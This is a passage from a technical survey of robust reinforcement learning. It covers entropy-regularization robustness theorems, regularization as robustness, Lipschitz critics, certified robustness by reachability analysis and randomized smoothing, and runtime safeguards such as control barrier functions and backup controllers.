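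| MaxEnt (0.73, 0.27) | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.5 |

The MaxEnt policy's nominal return is 0.27 lower and its worst-case return is 0.31 higher, which is a reasonable tradeoff if the set describes errors that could occur.

The set is odd, however, because its worst cases lower one action's reward and raise the other's. Against the MaxEnt policy, the worst case gives both actions a reward of 1.62. Against the policy that always takes action 1, the adversary can push that action's reward down to 1.31 only by raising the reward for action 2 without limit. The set excludes the simpler error in which the reward for action 1 is 1.5 and the reward for action 2 is still 1. Including this error requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least 0.97, which lowers every guarantee in the table by 0.28. Under the rewards in this error, always taking action 1 would return 1.5 and the MaxEnt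 policy only 1.37.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restore the missing constant and allow any $\alpha$. In their version a budget of zero already admits the original reward, and the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \varepsilon - \alpha \sum_t \bigl(\log A - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))]\bigr)$$

if one adds up the steps. The policy loses $\alpha$ times the amount by which its entropy falls short of the maximum. The budget $\varepsilon$ lowers all policies' guarantees equally, so the same MaxEnt policy is optimal for every budget. Training therefore gives engineers no information about how large a budget they need.

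The coefficient $\alpha$ changes the shape of the set. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the adversary cuts the reward of only one of two actions. The largest possible cut approaches 0.5 as $\alpha$ approaches zero, is 0.83 at $\alpha = 1$, and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit, because only the average cut then matters. Ashlag and colleagues prove this pattern for a related regularizer and expect it to hold for policy entropy too. An appendix by Eysenbach and Levine finds instead that a larger $\alpha$ shrinks the set. The two results are compatible because the appendix leaves out the allowance of $\alpha \log A$ that keeps the original reward in the set.

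### The dynamics theorem

For disturbed dynamics $\tilde p$, Eysenbach and Levine require a positive reward and train the policy on a different one, which they call pessimistic:

$$\bar r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}[s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t]$$

The second term is the entropy of the next state under the nominal dynamics. It favours actions with unpredictable results, which should be harder for an adversary to exploit. The uncertainty set limits

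$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \log \sum_{a',\,s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t,a')}\Bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

and the theorem states that, throughout this set, the return plus entropy is at least $\exp(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi; p, \bar r) + \log T)$. A corollary gives the same bound for the return alone. The proof has three steps:

1. Write the return under $\tilde p$ as an average under $p$, with each path weighted by how much more or less likely $\tilde p$ makes it. Take the logarithm and apply Jensen's inequality twice. This gives a lower bound in which the disturbance appears only as a sum of terms $\log p - \log \tilde p$.
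2. Treat each of these terms as a cut in the reward.
3. Apply the reward argument to the action and next state together. Their joint entropy is the policy's entropy plus that of the dynamics, which explains the extra term in $\bar r$.

Setting $\tilde p = p$ provides the same check as before. With $S$ possible next states, every ratio is 1 and the sum is $AS$, so the set contains the nominal dynamics only if $\varepsilon \ge T\log(AS)$. The proof also drops the same constant. With it restored, the lower bound on the return is

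$$\exp\bigl(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi; p, \bar r) + \log T - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

A one-step task shows that the constant matters. Suppose the reward is always 1, there are two actions, and five next states are equally likely whatever the policy does. For a policy that picks actions at random, the printed bound is $2 \times 5 = 10$, although the return is always 1. With $\varepsilon = \log 10$, the corrected bound is 1.

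The corrected bound becomes very weak over longer tasks. Suppose the same task lasts ten steps, and the policy and the dynamics have a combined entropy of 1.5 per step instead of the maximum, $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. The return is 10 under any dynamics, but the bound is 0.003. The bound is close to the nominal return only if both the actions and their results are almost uniformly random.

Eysenbach and Levine also prove a lemma on the size of the set. In their argument, $\varepsilon$ is $T$ times the sum of the average entropies of the policy and the disturbed dynamics, so it is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy. From this they conclude that a larger $\alpha$ gives a larger set. But the policy's entropy is at most $\log A$ per step, so the lemma alone can't show that $\varepsilon$ reaches the $T\log(AS)$ needed to include the nominal dynamics.

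Continuous states make the problem worse. In one of the paper's worked examples, the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise, and the adversary shifts the next state by $\beta$ and doubles the variance. The budget then limits $\beta^2/2$ plus a constant, so it is easy to interpret as a bound on the shift. But Eysenbach and Levine note that the divergence is infinite if the adversary leaves the variance unchanged. The set therefore excludes the nominal dynamics at every $\varepsilon$.

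The pessimistic reward divides $\log r$ by the length of the task, so the entropy bonus outweighs it in long tasks. If the choice between rewards of 2 and 1 recurs 200 times, the MaxEnt policy for the pessimistic reward takes the better action 50.1 percent of the time.

### Experiments

The experiments train on the tasks' ordinary rewards, so they are more a test of MaxEnt RL in common use than of the theorem. Most use soft actor-critic (SAC), the best-known MaxEnt algorithm.

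Eysenbach and Levine compared MaxEnt RL with the two action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues, in which an adversary either replaces the policy's actions or blends its own with them. They trained each policy on simulated walking and running robots with one set of masses, then tested it with different masses. MaxEnt RL did at least as well as the action-robust methods, and often better, when the entropy coefficient was large, but not when it was small.

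SAC is newer than the algorithm that the action-robust methods are built on, which might explain the difference. Eysenbach and Levine therefore gave those methods larger networks, a second value network or more exploration. These changes generally helped little, but larger networks made the action-replacing method the best of all on a hopping robot with greatly increased mass.

In a second test, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the experimenters displaced the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Every policy did well without the displacement, but only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient still did well when the displacement was large.

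The third task was to insert a peg into a hole. A search algorithm found the most harmful shift of the hole for each policy, so this test comes closest to a worst case. Both ordinary and MaxEnt policies succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the MaxEnt policy still succeeded, and at larger shifts neither did. The MaxEnt policy had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary policy always took the same one.

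A navigation task showed how MaxEnt RL differs from simply adding noise. The agent had to pass between penalized regions before reaching open ground. Its policy was nearly deterministic near the penalized regions and more random in the open, so it often got around a new obstacle there. Adding equal noise everywhere to an ordinary policy could also get the agent past the obstacle, but sent it into the penalized regions.

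The test of adversarial rewards is less informative. On four standard control tasks, only MaxEnt RL achieved a high return under the worst reward in the set. Eysenbach and Levine compute that reward as $r(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$, which averages to the return plus the entropy. The test therefore measured nearly the same objective that MaxEnt RL, unlike its competitors, was trained to maximize.

The theorem does not explain the success with changed masses either, which remains an empirical finding. The simulator in those tasks computes a single next state for each action, so a heavier robot always reaches a different next state. The disturbed dynamics then give the nominal next state zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite, so no value of $\varepsilon$ covers the change. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics have finite entropy, which rules out such simulators when states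 are continuous.

### How simple the method is

MaxEnt RL is easy to run because it needs no adversary or second simulator, and standard software already includes it. Its one extra setting, $\alpha$, takes some work to choose. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\alpha$ by ten, so a value that is large for one task may be small for another. Eysenbach and Levine used 0.01 for pushing the puck past an obstacle and 10 for pressing a button.

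The guarantee is harder to use because the set in the theorem depends on which states the policy visits. Two policies therefore have guarantees over different sets, and engineers cannot compare the guarantees directly. For rewards, engineers can instead apply the limit separately in every state, at $\varepsilon/T$ per step, as Eysenbach and Levine do in their examples. This smaller set does not depend on the policy, and the worst-case return over it is the same because the adversary's best choice already meets the limit in every state.

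In the lemma, the size of the set depends on the entropy of the trained policy, so engineers learn the size only after training. They cannot start from a requirement such as "friction may change by 20 percent" and derive $\alpha$ from it. Kim and Sreenath's method is more complicated, but it lets engineers set a Kullback-Leibler radius before training.

Unlike a Kullback-Leibler ball, the dynamics set can include outcomes that are impossible under the nominal model, but it excludes any disturbance that makes a nominally possible outcome impossible. For example, where the simulator predicts no slipping, the set can include dynamics in which the robot slips occasionally, but not dynamics in which it slips every time.

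Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge several of these limits. They write that MaxEnt RL may not be robust over more conventional sets, including Kullback-Leibler balls, and that how the sets are related is an open question. They also say that the pessimistic reward is hard to estimate unless the dynamics are equally random everywhere, in which case the entropy term is a constant that engineers can ignore. They present MaxEnt RL as a simple robust method with a formal guarantee, not as the best one.

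An appendix covers the case where engineers choose the set themselves. For any list of rewards, there is another reward whose MaxEnt policy is robust over the list, but constructing that reward exactly requires already knowing the robust policy. On small problems with five actions and five candidate rewards, an approximate method reached 91 percent of the best worst-case reward, compared with 60 percent for choosing actions uniformly at random. For a finite list and known dynamics, the linear program in the previous section gives the exact answer.

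### Regularization as robustness

Entropy is one example of a regularizer, a term that designers add to an objective to discourage extreme solutions. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) study the general relation between regularization and robustness in the opposite direction, starting with an uncertainty set and deriving the regularizer it implies.

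Suppose the rewards in each state can change by any vector of Euclidean length at most $\rho$. The most harmful change points directly against the policy's action probabilities, so the worst expected reward in state $s$ is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) - \rho\,\lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s)\rVert$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, always taking action 1 is the best policy as long as $\rho$ is at most 1. At $\rho = 2$ that policy guarantees 0, while the best policy takes action 1 about 69 percent of the time and guarantees 0.18. Here the engineers choose $\rho$ first, and the uncertainty set always contains the nominal reward. In Derman and colleagues' account, the entropy bonus instead corresponds to a set that depends on the policy. The adversary must raise the reward of every action by at least $\log(1/\pi(a \mid s))$, so the set again excludes the nominal reward unless the policy is deterministic.

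Uncertain transition probabilities require a second term. If they can change by a vector of length at most $\kappa$, the penalty in each state becomes

$$\lVert\pi(\cdot \mid s)\rVert\,\bigl(\rho + \gamma\kappa\lVert v\rVert\bigr)$$

where $v$ is the vector of all state values. The penalty now depends on both the policy and the values, hence "twice regularized". Derman and colleagues conclude that a regularizer on the policy alone accounts only for uncertain rewards.

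The formula replaces the search for the worst model in every state. On a 25-cell grid, complete planning took 0.01 seconds without robustness, 0.03 seconds with the regularizer, and 119 seconds with a general-purpose robust method. The two robust methods agreed on the value of a test policy, as the theory predicts.

To prove that this faster method converges, Derman and colleagues limit $\kappa$ to less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{S})$, which is about 0.001 for 100 states and $\gamma = 0.99$. Their ball also includes transition probabilities that don't add up to 1, which can make the method too pessimistic. For example, if a system has 25 states, all worth 100, it makes no difference which state comes next, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.02$ the formula still subtracts 9 from the value of a deterministic action.

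*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to learning from experience and to neural networks. Continuous states are an obstacle because $\lVert v\rVert$ then involves infinitely many values. Zhang and colleagues therefore define their sensitivity-based uncertainty set over the parameters of the transition model instead.

Husain and colleagues (2021) and *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans and colleagues, 2022) had also connected regularization with uncertain rewards. Their results cover many regularizers and give a robust interpretation of SAC. Derman and colleagues object that Husain and colleagues regularize how often the policy visits each state and action, which leaves the link to ordinary policy regularization unclear and provides no Bellman equation. They also criticize Eysenbach and Levine for analysing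 rewards and dynamics separately, since an adversary might change both. Eysenbach and Levine suggest covering both by treating the reward as part of the state.

The equivalence also explains what the KL penalty in RLHF protects against. Let $U$ be the predicted reward, $\tilde r$ the true one and $\pi_0$ the original language model. By the same argument as for entropy, the penalized objective $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ is the policy's worst-case reward over all $\tilde r$ that satisfy

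$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{(U - \tilde r)/\beta}\bigr] \le 1$$

This set is fixed in advance and contains the case $\tilde r = U$, so the objective is a valid lower bound with no missing constant. Engineers can enlarge the set by subtracting a budget. With $\beta = 1$ and a budget of 0.1, the enlarged set covers an error of 4.7 on a response the original model writes one time in a thousand, but only 0.19 on a response the model writes half the time. The penalty therefore protects best against overrating unusual responses. A heavy-tailed error makes the average on the left infinite, so no finite budget covers it, consistent with the failure of KL penalties described in the previous section.

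### Smooth value functions

Another regularizer limits how sharply the value function can change. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its values at two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. If a policy's nominal value function has this property, a disturbance of Wasserstein size $\epsilon$ can lower the expected next-state value by at most $L\epsilon$, because each unit of distance costs at most $L$. Over the whole run, the loss of return is at most

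$$\frac{\gamma L \epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L = 2$ per centimetre and $\epsilon = 0.5$ cm, that is 9. A smoother value function gives a better guarantee for every $\epsilon$, so designers can aim for smoothness without first choosing a radius.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, apply this idea to the critic, the network that estimates values during training. Their method builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that does not need an entropy bonus. It makes two changes:

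1. Use the value of a worse state near each recorded next state, as Queeney and colleagues do. A search of ten small steps along the critic's gradient finds this state.
2. While training the critic, penalize steep gradients.

The search needs a radius, so the complete method still includes a designed disturbance. The search corresponds to a Wasserstein set if the dynamics are deterministic, but Chen and colleagues note that this may not hold for random dynamics.

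They tested policies in 121 simulated environments, with masses and friction between 0.2 and 1.8 times their training values. On a cart with a pole, the search helped when the masses were low, with or without the gradient penalty. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the full method received more reward than the alternatives when the robot was no heavier than in training and friction was normal or high. It also did so in the training environment, so some of its advantage may come from better learning. The method also produced smoother actions, including on a real four-legged Unitree Go2 robot.

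The true value function may not be smooth even when the critic is. The true value drops suddenly at the edge of a table or when a foot hits the ground, and a critic that smooths over the drop will overestimate the value of nearby states. The penalty also applies only at states visited during training. The bound above requires a proven $L$ for the policy's true value function, which this method does not provide.

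### Objections to entropy, and a different kind of entropy

Ashlag and colleagues prove that no regularizer that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics can exactly reproduce the effect of uncertain dynamics. If every step gives the same reward, the return is the same under all dynamics, so the regularizer would have to be zero. Since it does not depend on the reward, it would also be zero for every other reward, even when the dynamics affect the return. Entropy regularization can still give a lower bound on the worst-case return, but not its exact value.

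In the earlier example, policy A returns 10 in ordinary environments and −50 in harsh ones, while policy B always returns 5. A robust method would choose B. A MaxEnt learner that treats A and B as two actions and trains in the ordinary environment chooses B less than half the time, whatever the entropy coefficient, because B's return is lower there. As the coefficient grows, the probability of choosing B approaches one half, and the learner's expected return in the harsh environment approaches −22.5.

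Ashlag and colleagues also show that for any entropy coefficient and any chosen amount, there is a problem in which the entropy bonus lowers the average of the worst outcomes by that amount. Random actions spread the results, and the bonus rewards randomness whether the resulting variation is harmless or dangerous.

Their alternative is state entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its time over many states. A policy with random actions may still follow one main route with small deviations, and a single wall can block it. State entropy encourages several routes. Their lower bound for changed dynamics subtracts both the budget and the logarithm of the number of states, so it avoids the problem in the 2021 theorem.

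They compared the regularizers in a grid maze and in the puck-pushing task, using the largest coefficients that reduced nominal performance by less than 5 percent. When a large wall blocked the usual route, policies with state entropy did clearly better than those with policy entropy alone. When small obstacles covered the whole maze, both regularizers helped, and policy entropy was slightly ahead. The 5 percent limit may explain why policy entropy did worse against walls than in the 2021 experiments, where only large coefficients had worked.

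State entropy is harder to estimate than policy entropy. With only four simulated runs per estimate, regularizing state entropy had no clear advantage over regularizing policy entropy. Performance in the training environment hardly changed, so engineers would notice the problem only if they also tested disturbed environments.

Random actions may also help with disturbances that neither theorem addresses. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) found that entropy-regularized policies were more robust to noisy observations in simulations of chaotic systems. The paper relates this robustness to measures of the trained policy's complexity.

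The strongest evidence against large entropy coefficients comes from tasks that need precise actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which actions are numbers between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 receives a reward of 1, and any other receives −20. In the bad state, every action receives −1.

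An ordinary learner chooses the good state and earns 1. With $\alpha = 1$, MaxEnt RL values the bad state at about −0.3, because the policy can act completely at random there without further loss. It values the good state at about −0.6, because success there requires a narrow range of actions. The optimal MaxEnt policy therefore goes to the bad state about 58 percent of the time. More training would not help, because this is the correct solution to the MaxEnt problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that structures like this can be added to any problem to make the optimal MaxEnt policy match the worst policy, without changing the truly optimal policy.

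They found the same effect in realistic simulations. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of the drone but always failed with a realistic one. SAC did better than PPO on three other tasks, including the standard hopping robot, where its risky moves during training led to better solutions.

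To check the explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic without the entropy bonus and used its values wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. This largely corrected the vehicle's and the drone's errors. They do not propose the method as a practical algorithm, because measuring the disagreement requires comparing values across the possible actions in each state, which is unrealistic when there are many dimensions.

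## Certificates and runtime safeguards for a trained policy

Most of the methods covered so far build robustness into training. Engineers can instead train a policy in whatever way is easiest and get the guarantee separately. One option is a certificate, a proof that the finished policy performs acceptably under every disturbance in a stated set. The other is a runtime safeguard, a simpler second component that overrides the policy when its next action would be dangerous.

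Certifying a fragile policy does not make it more robust. If small errors can derail the policy, the proof will cover only tiny errors or fail altogether. Much of the research on certificates therefore also involves changing how policies are trained, so that they are easier to certify.

### Reachability analysis

A test run follows one state at a time. Reachability analysis follows a set that contains every state the system could be in:

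1. Start with the set of possible initial states, and enlarge it by the largest error the sensors may make.
2. Push this set through the policy's neural network to get a set that contains every action the policy could choose.
3. Apply the dynamics to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat until the end of the task.

If none of these sets touches an obstacle, no permitted error can cause a collision. The discounted sum of the lowest reward in each set is a lower bound on the return.

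Computing the exact set of outputs is NP-hard for common networks, so verification tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If that set is too large, the proof fails even for a safe policy. Suppose a robot should stay on a line. Its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, and at every step the robot corrects half of the measured distance. If it starts within 1 of the line, it is within 0.55 after one step and 0.325 after two, and the bound approaches 0.1. A cruder calculation that treats the position and the correction as independent gives 1.55 and then 2.375, because it includes cases where a robot at distance 1 moves further away.

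Many tools avoid this error by using zonotopes, sets of the form

$$\{\, c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\}$$

Here $c$ is the centre, and each column of $G$ gives the effect of one source of uncertainty. The position and the correction share a source, so the calculation can preserve the dependence between them.

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also pass sets through the network during training. They compute the set of actions the policy might choose if each component of the observation were wrong by up to $\epsilon$, then penalize the size of that set. They tested the method on a navigation task, a pendulum and two simplified quadrotors, using small networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons.

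They could verify the resulting policies for errors up to nine times as large as with other training methods. Policies trained against simulated attacks held up well against the same kind of attack, but their verified return was no better than after ordinary training. Set-based training also made verification faster. On the navigation task, four verification tools took the following times:

| Tool | Ordinary policy | Set-trained policy |
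|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | Failed | 4 s |
| NNV | Failed | 1,903 s |

Set-trained policies can be more cautious. One quadrotor reached its target later with a set-trained policy than with an ordinary one, and ordinary training can give better results when errors are small or absent. Scaling to larger problems is a more serious obstacle. Wendl and colleagues tested their method on a standard simulated hopping robot, but they write that a provable lower bound on the return is infeasible for such systems.

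The proof also assumes that the engineers know the dynamics, up to a stated bound. In the line-following example, if bumps in the floor can also move the robot by up to 0.2 at every step, the limit on its distance from the line rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Wendl and colleagues point to methods for choosing a model whose reachable sets contain all the recorded behavior of the real system, but a new surface could still produce larger bumps than those recorded.

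### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't require analyzing the network. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy receives it. A small change by an attacker is then hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can't affect the policy's behavior much on average.

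The attacker can alter every observation and can adapt to what has happened so far. The limit applies to the whole run. If $\epsilon_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$, the total perturbation must satisfy

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \lVert \epsilon_t \rVert^2} \le B$$

Suppose the policy succeeds with probability at least $p$ when it receives noise but no attack. Its probability of success under any permitted attack is then at least

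$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $p = 0.95$ and a total perturbation of half the noise scale, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$, so the certified probability is $\Phi(1.145) \approx 0.87$. It falls to 0.74 if the perturbation equals the noise scale, and to 0.36 if it is twice as large.

The proof shows that no attack does more damage than one that spends the whole budget on one number in the first observation. Without the attack, the policy in this case succeeds whenever the noise on that number is below $1.645\sigma$. The attack adds $0.5\sigma$, so the noise has to be below $1.145\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues construct a problem in which this happens, so improving the bound requires further assumptions about the environment or the policy.

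Engineers estimate $p$ by running the noisy policy many times. If 9,500 of 10,000 runs succeed, allowing for sampling error lowers the certified probability by less than 0.01. To certify an average return, they apply the bound to the probability of exceeding each possible return, then combine the results.

Earlier certificates often showed that the policy's action would stay the same at every step. That approach can fail if an attack changes even one unimportant action, such as a move in Pong while the ball is far away. A bound on the whole run allows some actions to change. *CROP* (2021) applies smoothing noise either to the whole trajectory or to each state separately.

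A bound on the whole run weakens as the run gets longer. An attacker who makes a change of size $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps uses a budget of $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$, so a run 100 times as long needs ten times as much noise for the same certificate. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful bounds for a single round of Pong, but not for a full game. Their bound allows for one early error ruining everything afterwards, whereas rounds of Pong are nearly independent.

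### Certified returns

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, and on two video games, Freeway and one round of Pong. In the pole and Pong tasks, the return certified for the smoothed policy was higher than the return of an undefended policy under an actual attack.

But smoothing can ruin the performance of a policy that can't cope with the noise. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that earlier smoothed policies lost every or nearly every point in Pong, even without an attack. They train a second network to remove the noise before the policy acts in video games, and they train the policy with the noise present for simulated walking robots. The table gives their results for versions that also use an existing robust training method. The smaller and larger perturbations are 0.001 and 0.005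 per step in the three games, and 0.002 and 0.01 for the two robots, Walker and Hopper.

| Task | Return without attack | Certified, smaller perturbation | Certified, larger perturbation | Best earlier smoothed policy, larger perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 18 | −21 |
| Freeway | 33 | 31 | 28 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 39,380 | 36,200 | 14,001 | 9,501 |
| Walker | 4,566 | 4,496 | 4,420 | 2,178 |
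| Hopper | 2,894 | 2,783 | 2,661 | 1,473 |

These perturbations are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one grey level out of 255 is a perturbation of 0.0039, and the larger perturbation in the games allows little more than that in each frame. The attacker can also use the whole budget in a single frame, but over 2,500 steps the total is 0.25, enough to change one pixel by 64 grey levels.

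The RoadRunner result also has a statistical problem. Its larger perturbation can be as large as five times the noise scale. If the certificate concerns the median return, it depends on a return so low that only about one noisy run in 3.5 million falls below it. The figure of 14,001 is hard to trust without millions of test runs.

Robust training still matters for some certificates. On Walker, the same method without robust training certified a return of 2,189 at the larger perturbation, about half of what it certified with it. The smoothed policy also takes more computation to run because it processes several noisy copies of each observation. In Pong, reducing the number of copies from 100 to five cut the time per step from 0.115 to 0.009 seconds, with nearly the same return.

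*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have larger certificates. An attacker can most easily change a decision when two actions have almost the same estimated value, so the method rewards a wide gap between the best action and the runner-up. A second network, trained in the ordinary way, keeps the estimates from becoming unrealistic. In one version of the pole task, with a noise scale of 0.4, the method doubled the certified return for total perturbations between 0.2 and 1. The gains in three video games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most tasks, and the method works only when the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions.

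Smoothing still reduces ordinary performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that it lowered the success rate without attacks to about 65 percent for every policy tested. The paper therefore deploys the policy without smoothing and uses the certificate to check how smoothly the policy behaves, so the certificate provides no guarantee for the deployed policy.

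### Altered observations and altered dynamics

Most of these certificates cover false observations and assume the dynamics are unchanged. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends smoothing to an objective that penalizes risk, but the attacker still alters what the policy observes.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) extends certification to an attacker who changes a limited number of actions. It randomizes the policy's choice of action, much as smoothing randomizes its observations. The method also gives tighter bounds for altered observations, though the advantage shrinks as the noise increases. Neither bound covers a change in the robot's mass or the floor's friction that affects every step.

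A certificate that covers sensor error may not cover a change in the dynamics. For example, a certificate might prove that a car will start to brake in time even if its distance sensor is wrong by a metre. On a wet road, the car may still hit the obstacle even if the sensor is accurate. Reachability analysis can include a bound on the dynamics, but the tools can't yet handle many of the systems people use reinforcement learning for.

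### Control barrier functions

A runtime safeguard checks each action the policy proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. It doesn't require a proof about the neural network, but engineers still have to know how the system will respond to the replacement actions.

A car travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ can stop within $v^2/(2a)$ if its brakes can always produce a deceleration of at least $a$. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 25 m if the assumed deceleration is 8 m/s² and 40 m if it is 5 m/s².

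A control barrier function is a number that stays at or above zero as long as the system can remain safe. For the car, it can be the spare distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The safeguard limits how fast $h$ may fall by requiring $\dot h \ge -\kappa h$, where $\dot h$ is the rate of change and $\kappa$ is a constant that the engineers choose. As $h$ gets closer to zero, it has to fall more slowly, so it never becomes negative. For the car, this condition limits the acceleration $u$ to

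$$u \le a\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right)$$

If the policy's command meets the limit, the safeguard passes it unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that does. When no spare distance is left, the limit is $-a$, or full braking. Full braking meets the condition whenever $h$ is at least zero, so a safe command is always available.

Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle, $\kappa$ is 1 per second, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s². If the assumed deceleration is 8 m/s², the limit is 2 m/s² and the safeguard allows the command. If it is 5 m/s², the limit is −2.5 m/s², so the safeguard brakes instead.

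The guarantee therefore depends on the assumed deceleration, just as a robust policy's guarantee depends on its uncertainty set. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s. If the engineers assume 8 m/s² and the wet road allows only 5 m/s², the car starts full braking 25 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 12 m/s. If they assume 5 m/s² and the dry road allows 8 m/s², the car can stop 15 m earlier than necessary. The lower assumption also reduces the speed at which the car may drive. If its sensors reach 25 m ahead, the limit is 20 m/s when the assumed deceleration is 8 m/s² and 15.8 m/s when it is 5 m/s².

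A simple formula for $h$ is enough for the car. Finding a valid function is much harder for a walking robot, whose ability to recover depends on its joints, momentum and footing together. Queeney and colleagues note that barrier functions and similar filters often need extra assumptions about the dynamics. They also cite methods that learn to recognize dangerous states when the dynamics are unknown. Those methods need less prior knowledge, but an error in recognizing a dangerous state can allow a dangerous action.

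### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers can also pair the learned policy with a simple backup controller that they have verified. The backup might brake in a straight line, level an aircraft's wings or make a drone hover. At every step, a monitor carries out the following check:

1. Receive the learned policy's proposed action.
2. Predict every state that this action could lead to within the disturbance bound.
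3. Check that the backup could keep the system safe from all of those states.
4. Carry out the proposed action if the check succeeds. Otherwise, switch to the backup.

The system starts in a state from which the backup is safe, and every permitted action leads to another such state, so a safe backup is always available, whatever the policy proposes. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, the assumed deceleration is 5 m/s², and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The car would cover 2.0 m and then need 40.8 m to stop, so the monitor permits the action if at least 42.8 m remain.

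Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, but not the learned policy. They can retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof, which is useful because regulators are concerned about systems that keep learning. They can also tighten the disturbance bound without retraining, whereas a method such as SPiDR builds its safety margin into the policy.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) examines such an arrangement for an aircraft. A neural network generates pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands, and a runtime assurance module filters them. A human safety pilot watches the aircraft and can take over at any time. A separate monitor hands control to the pilot if the aircraft's reported position is outside preset limits.

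The pilot and the second monitor provide protection if the filter fails. The pilot takes time to react, and an aircraft flying at 200 m/s travels 200 m during each second of delay, so the preset limits need to allow for that distance. The study is a hazard analysis, which looks for ways the parts of a system could interact badly. It helps engineers find design errors, but it can't establish how often the safeguard would work in flight.

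### Safety without return

A safeguard's guarantee covers the safety constraint but not the worst-case return, so a system can stay safe while achieving nothing. For example, if a warehouse robot's policy keeps directing it into a blocked aisle and the safeguard keeps stopping it, the robot avoids hitting anyone but delivers no parcels. Interventions can also put the robot in situations absent from training, where the policy may perform badly.

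This trade-off is still worthwhile in many deployments, because a late delivery is easier to correct than an injury. Operators can monitor the return, pause the system and improve the policy, while the safeguard prevents irreversible failures.

Engineers can also bound the return lost to a safeguard that rarely intervenes, because the protected system behaves exactly as the policy would alone until the first intervention. Suppose each run returns between 0 and 100, the unprotected policy averages 80, and the safeguard intervenes in 5 percent of runs. The protected system then averages at least 75 in the same environment. But a policy that rarely triggers the safeguard on a dry floor may trigger it constantly on a wet one. To guarantee a return across the uncertainty set, engineers would therefore need to bound both the policy's return and the intervention rate in every environment.

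Training with the safeguard on lets the policy learn to avoid the blocked aisle instead of repeatedly driving towards it. Queeney and colleagues suggest combining their robust training with methods that correct unsafe actions. The robust training would target a good return under changed dynamics, and the correction would handle the remaining dangerous actions.

Herremans and colleagues try to improve the worst-case return at run time by planning against pessimistic predictions. When their method plans one step ahead, its calculation matches one application of the robust Bellman operator. Planning further ahead made a simulated hopping robot more robust to changes in mass, but the match is then no longer exact. The radius still needs tuning, since robustness improved as it rose to 0.075 but performance declined at 0.12.

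## Measured robustness against the complexity of the method

Engineers who choose a robust method also take on the work that comes with it. They may have to define an uncertainty set, train a second network or run several simulators at once. The table compares the main families:

| Method | To specify beforehand | Extra components | Added settings | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
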